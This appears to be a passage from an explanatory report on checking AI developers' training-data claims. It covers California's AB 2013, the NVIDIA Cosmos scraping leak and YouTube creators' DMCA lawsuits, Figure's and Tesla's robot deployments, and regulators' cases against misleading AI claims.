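California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data since 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), this includes the use of synthetic data, when the data was collected, and when the developer first used it. The date collection began could expose some false claims. If a company says it recorded a million hours but began collecting only three months before training, readers can work out how many people it would have needed.

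The law has large gaps, however. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that developers have to give only "high-level" information, a term the law does not define. The law also has no compliance mechanism and no provisions on trade secrets. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* lists exemptions for systems that deal with security, aircraft operation and national defence.

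PlainStamp's compliance guide, *California AB 2013*, says developers must also give the number of data points, but only in general ranges. A data point might be a video frame, a clip or an hour-long recording, so a range could satisfy the law without revealing how much video there was. The guide also says the law covers systems released since the start of 2022. That would include the first Cosmos models, so California's deadline for them came more than a year and a half before the EU's.

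It is unclear whether AB 2013 covers robot policies. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) notes that the law applies only to generative AI systems. The statute defines these as systems that generate synthetic content, such as text, images, video and audio, that resembles their training data. An imitation-learning policy generates movements that resemble its training data, but a court might not regard motor commands as content. A world model that produces video clearly falls within the definition.

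Voluntary disclosure is uneven. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* graded 13 companies. Midjourney, which makes image and video generators, scored 14 out of 100, while IBM scored 95, so low disclosure is partly a choice. The index did not include NVIDIA or any specialist robot company. It graded Google and Meta on their flagship models, so their scores are not evidence about their world models, Genie and V-JEPA 2.

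### The leak from NVIDIA

In August 2024, five months before NVIDIA announced Cosmos, 404 Media's *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping 'A Human Lifetime' of Videos Per Day* described an internal project with the same name, citing emails, Slack messages and other internal documents. A former employee told the outlet that staff had to scrape videos from Netflix, YouTube and other sources. When some employees asked whether they could legally use YouTube videos and datasets that academics had compiled for research, managers replied that they had clearance from the highest levels of the company.

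In the statement that 404 Media quoted, NVIDIA said its practice was "in full compliance with the letter and the spirit of copyright law" and did not dispute the collection.

Willison (2024), a programmer who summarised the report, adds that NVIDIA downloaded the videos with a program called yt-dlp, switching between internet addresses rented from Amazon. Switching addresses makes it harder for a website to recognise and block a heavy user. This later became important in court, because the creators accuse NVIDIA of getting round YouTube's protections.

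The figures in the leak changed as other outlets repeated them. Notebookcheck wrote that NVIDIA had compiled 38.5 million *hours* of video, but Law360's *Nvidia Faces More Allegations Of YouTube AI Scraping*, an account of a later lawsuit, gives 38.5 million video *URLs*. If the figure was in hours, NVIDIA had nearly twice as much video in 2024 as the 20 million hours it announced in January 2025. Those 20 million hours would average about 31 minutes per video if they came from 38.5 million URLs. URLs seem more likely, given the lawsuit's wording and the later total, but a list of URLs doesn't prove that the company had downloaded every video.

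A "human lifetime" of video a day is also ambiguous. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia accused of scraping 'A Human Lifetime' of videos per day* counted 16 waking hours a day for 73 years, or 426,320 hours. Notebookcheck reported 80 years' worth, or about 700,000 hours if counted at 24 hours a day. At those rates, NVIDIA could have collected 20 million hours in four to seven weeks. Downloading compressed high-definition video at 5 gigabytes per hour of footage would have required roughly 200 to 320 gigabits per second of bandwidth, which is feasible across many rented servers. So the leak makes NVIDIA's later claim about raw video more believable, though it doesn't confirm the total.

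### What the courts have decided

YouTube creators have sued NVIDIA twice. David Millette brought the first case within days of the 404 Media report. He accused the company of unjust enrichment and unfair competition, according to 404 Media. He dropped the case the following March, so no court decided whether the accusations were true.

The second case began on 26 November 2025. In Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint*, the owners of the YouTube channels H3H3 Productions, Mr.ShortGame Golf and Golfholics accuse NVIDIA of bypassing technical protections to scrape millions of copyrighted videos for Cosmos. They rely on the leaked messages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025).

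The YouTube creators' claim against NVIDIA depends on a distinction in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law. The Act bans people from bypassing a measure that controls *access* to a work, such as a password, but not one that only prevents *copying*, partly because some copying is legal as fair use. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *NVIDIA moves to dismiss YouTube creator Ted Entertainment's complaint* (2026), NVIDIA argues that the creators have not identified any access control on YouTube, since anyone can watch the videos for free. The creators argue that YouTube gives people access to a stream, not to the underlying file.

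NVIDIA's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss* (2026) set a hearing for 28 May. The creators amended their claims, and NVIDIA filed a further reply on 26 May, according to MLex's *Nvidia pushes to dismiss amended US DMCA claims over YouTube scraping* (2026). No ruling appears to have been reported by early December. In a motion to dismiss, the defendant argues that the plaintiffs would lose even if everything they allege were true, so filing one does not mean NVIDIA admitted scraping the videos.

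Creators have had some success against other companies. In autumn 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a proposed class action over the training data of Runway, which makes video generators and the world model GWM-1, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. In July 2024, 404 Media had published details of a leaked internal Runway spreadsheet of YouTube channels.

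Judges also let three lawsuits over other video generators proceed. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reported the first, against Snap, in August. In October, a California judge allowed a case against ByteDance over models such as MagicVideo, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). Days later, Judge Richard Seeborg allowed one against Apple, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026) reports that a similar claim against the music generator Udio could also proceed.

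None of these rulings establishes that a company scraped anything. According to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, the judge found that the creators had plausibly alleged that they were harmed and that ByteDance bypassed at least some protections. The creators still have to prove both. The rulings suggest that NVIDIA's legal argument may not succeed, although a judge in another case doesn't have to follow them.

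Amazon used a different defence when it asked a Seattle court to dismiss a lawsuit over its video generator, Nova Reel. It argued that the YouTubers suing it had not linked the model to particular datasets, so their allegations were "entirely speculative", according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*. If courts accept this argument, a company that says nothing about its training data will be safer from such lawsuits than one that names its sources.

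The possible damages also give developers a reason to stay silent. The DMCA allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing a protection. If a court counted 38.5 million separate acts, the minimum would be $7.7 billion. This figure is theoretical because the class might include only some of the videos and a court might count the acts differently.

If the NVIDIA case continues, the creators could demand download logs and lists of files. Those records would give outsiders their first good chance to check the 20-million-hour figure. But the public might not see them, because courts often keep commercial records confidential and the creators need to prove only what happened to their own class's videos.

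### Robots at work

A customer may have its own account of what a company's robots did, which can be compared with the company's claims about real-world experience. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had described a fleet of the company's humanoids doing end-to-end work at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In April 2025, Fortune reported a much smaller operation. BMW told the magazine that only one Figure robot worked there at a time, that its only job was loading metal parts, and that it had been practising outside production hours. Adcock called the article false and threatened to sue for defamation.

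In November 2025, Figure reported in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours over an 11-month deployment and loaded more than 90,000 parts for more than 30,000 cars. That is three parts and about 150 seconds of running time per car. Figure gives a cycle time of 84 seconds, so the robots had enough time to do the work, with some left over for waiting.

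The hours also fit BMW's description. Figure says the robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. At that rate, one robot would accumulate 1,250 hours in 25 weeks, about half the length of the deployment, and five robots working together would need only five weeks. Figure's report is therefore good evidence of months of useful factory work, but on a scale that one robot at a time could have managed. Figure reports accuracy above 99% per shift but does not publish the number of failures. At exactly 99%, the robots would have made 900 mistakes in 90,000 parts.

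In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots mixed drinks and chatted with guests at a company event near Los Angeles. Many guests and viewers thought the robots were acting by themselves. Bloomberg and others reported that people had controlled much of their behaviour remotely, and an operator speaking through one robot told a guest that it was "assisted by a human". Tesla had not made this clear in its presentation. The robots walked using their own software, so the event showed some autonomy, but the conversation and bartending were not evidence of what a trained policy could do.

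A company could still count hours of remote operation towards its training data. It would mislead people only if it also presented those hours as autonomous work. Customers' records should list remote and autonomous hours separately, along with every time a person took over.

### What company accounts can show

Most of the companies with the largest claims about robot data, including Generalist and Dyna, are private and publish no accounts. Publicly listed companies have to report their research spending, but often only as a single total. NVIDIA spent about $12.9 billion on research and development in its 2025 financial year. Renting its Cosmos cluster for three months, at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, would have cost about $32 million to $65 million, or at most about half a percent of that total. NVIDIA's accounts would therefore look much the same whether or not it had trained Cosmos.

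A smaller company would be easier to check. Unitree, which makes the G1 humanoid, has sought a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, where a prospectus has to break down research spending into items such as wages and materials. These figures limit how much data the company could have paid for. For example, a company that spent $5 million on all its research could not have paid people $10 an hour to record a million hours of video. Before drawing that conclusion, investors would have to check whether a supplier or customer had provided the recordings, and whether the company had listed some of the cost as an asset instead of an expense.

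A company's directors can face legal liability for false statements in its prospectus, so a figure for hours of recordings would deserve more trust there than in an interview. The prospectus still can't confirm the dataset's size, because a company can spend heavily on recordings and throw most of them away.

### Penalties for false claims about AI

Regulators have punished false statements about AI under ordinary laws against fraud and misleading advertising. They do not appear to have brought a case over how much data was used to train a robot policy or world model, but several other cases involve similar claims.

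In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system eliminated the need for people to take orders. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders had required human help. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid no fine, partly because of its poor finances.

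In a more serious case, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud in April 2025. They allege that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did so by hand. Nate was a private company, so the same laws would apply to a robot start-up that isn't publicly traded. A start-up could face a similar case if it raised money by demonstrating a supposedly autonomous robot that a hidden operator controlled.

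The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, also challenged Workado's claim that its tool was 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text. The FTC said that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text, and that the company had built it for academic writing. In 2025, Workado accepted an order that forbids it from making such claims without reliable evidence. A robot company could face the same objection if it advertised 99% success at folding boxes after testing only on familiar ones, and customers reasonably expected the robot to fold any box.
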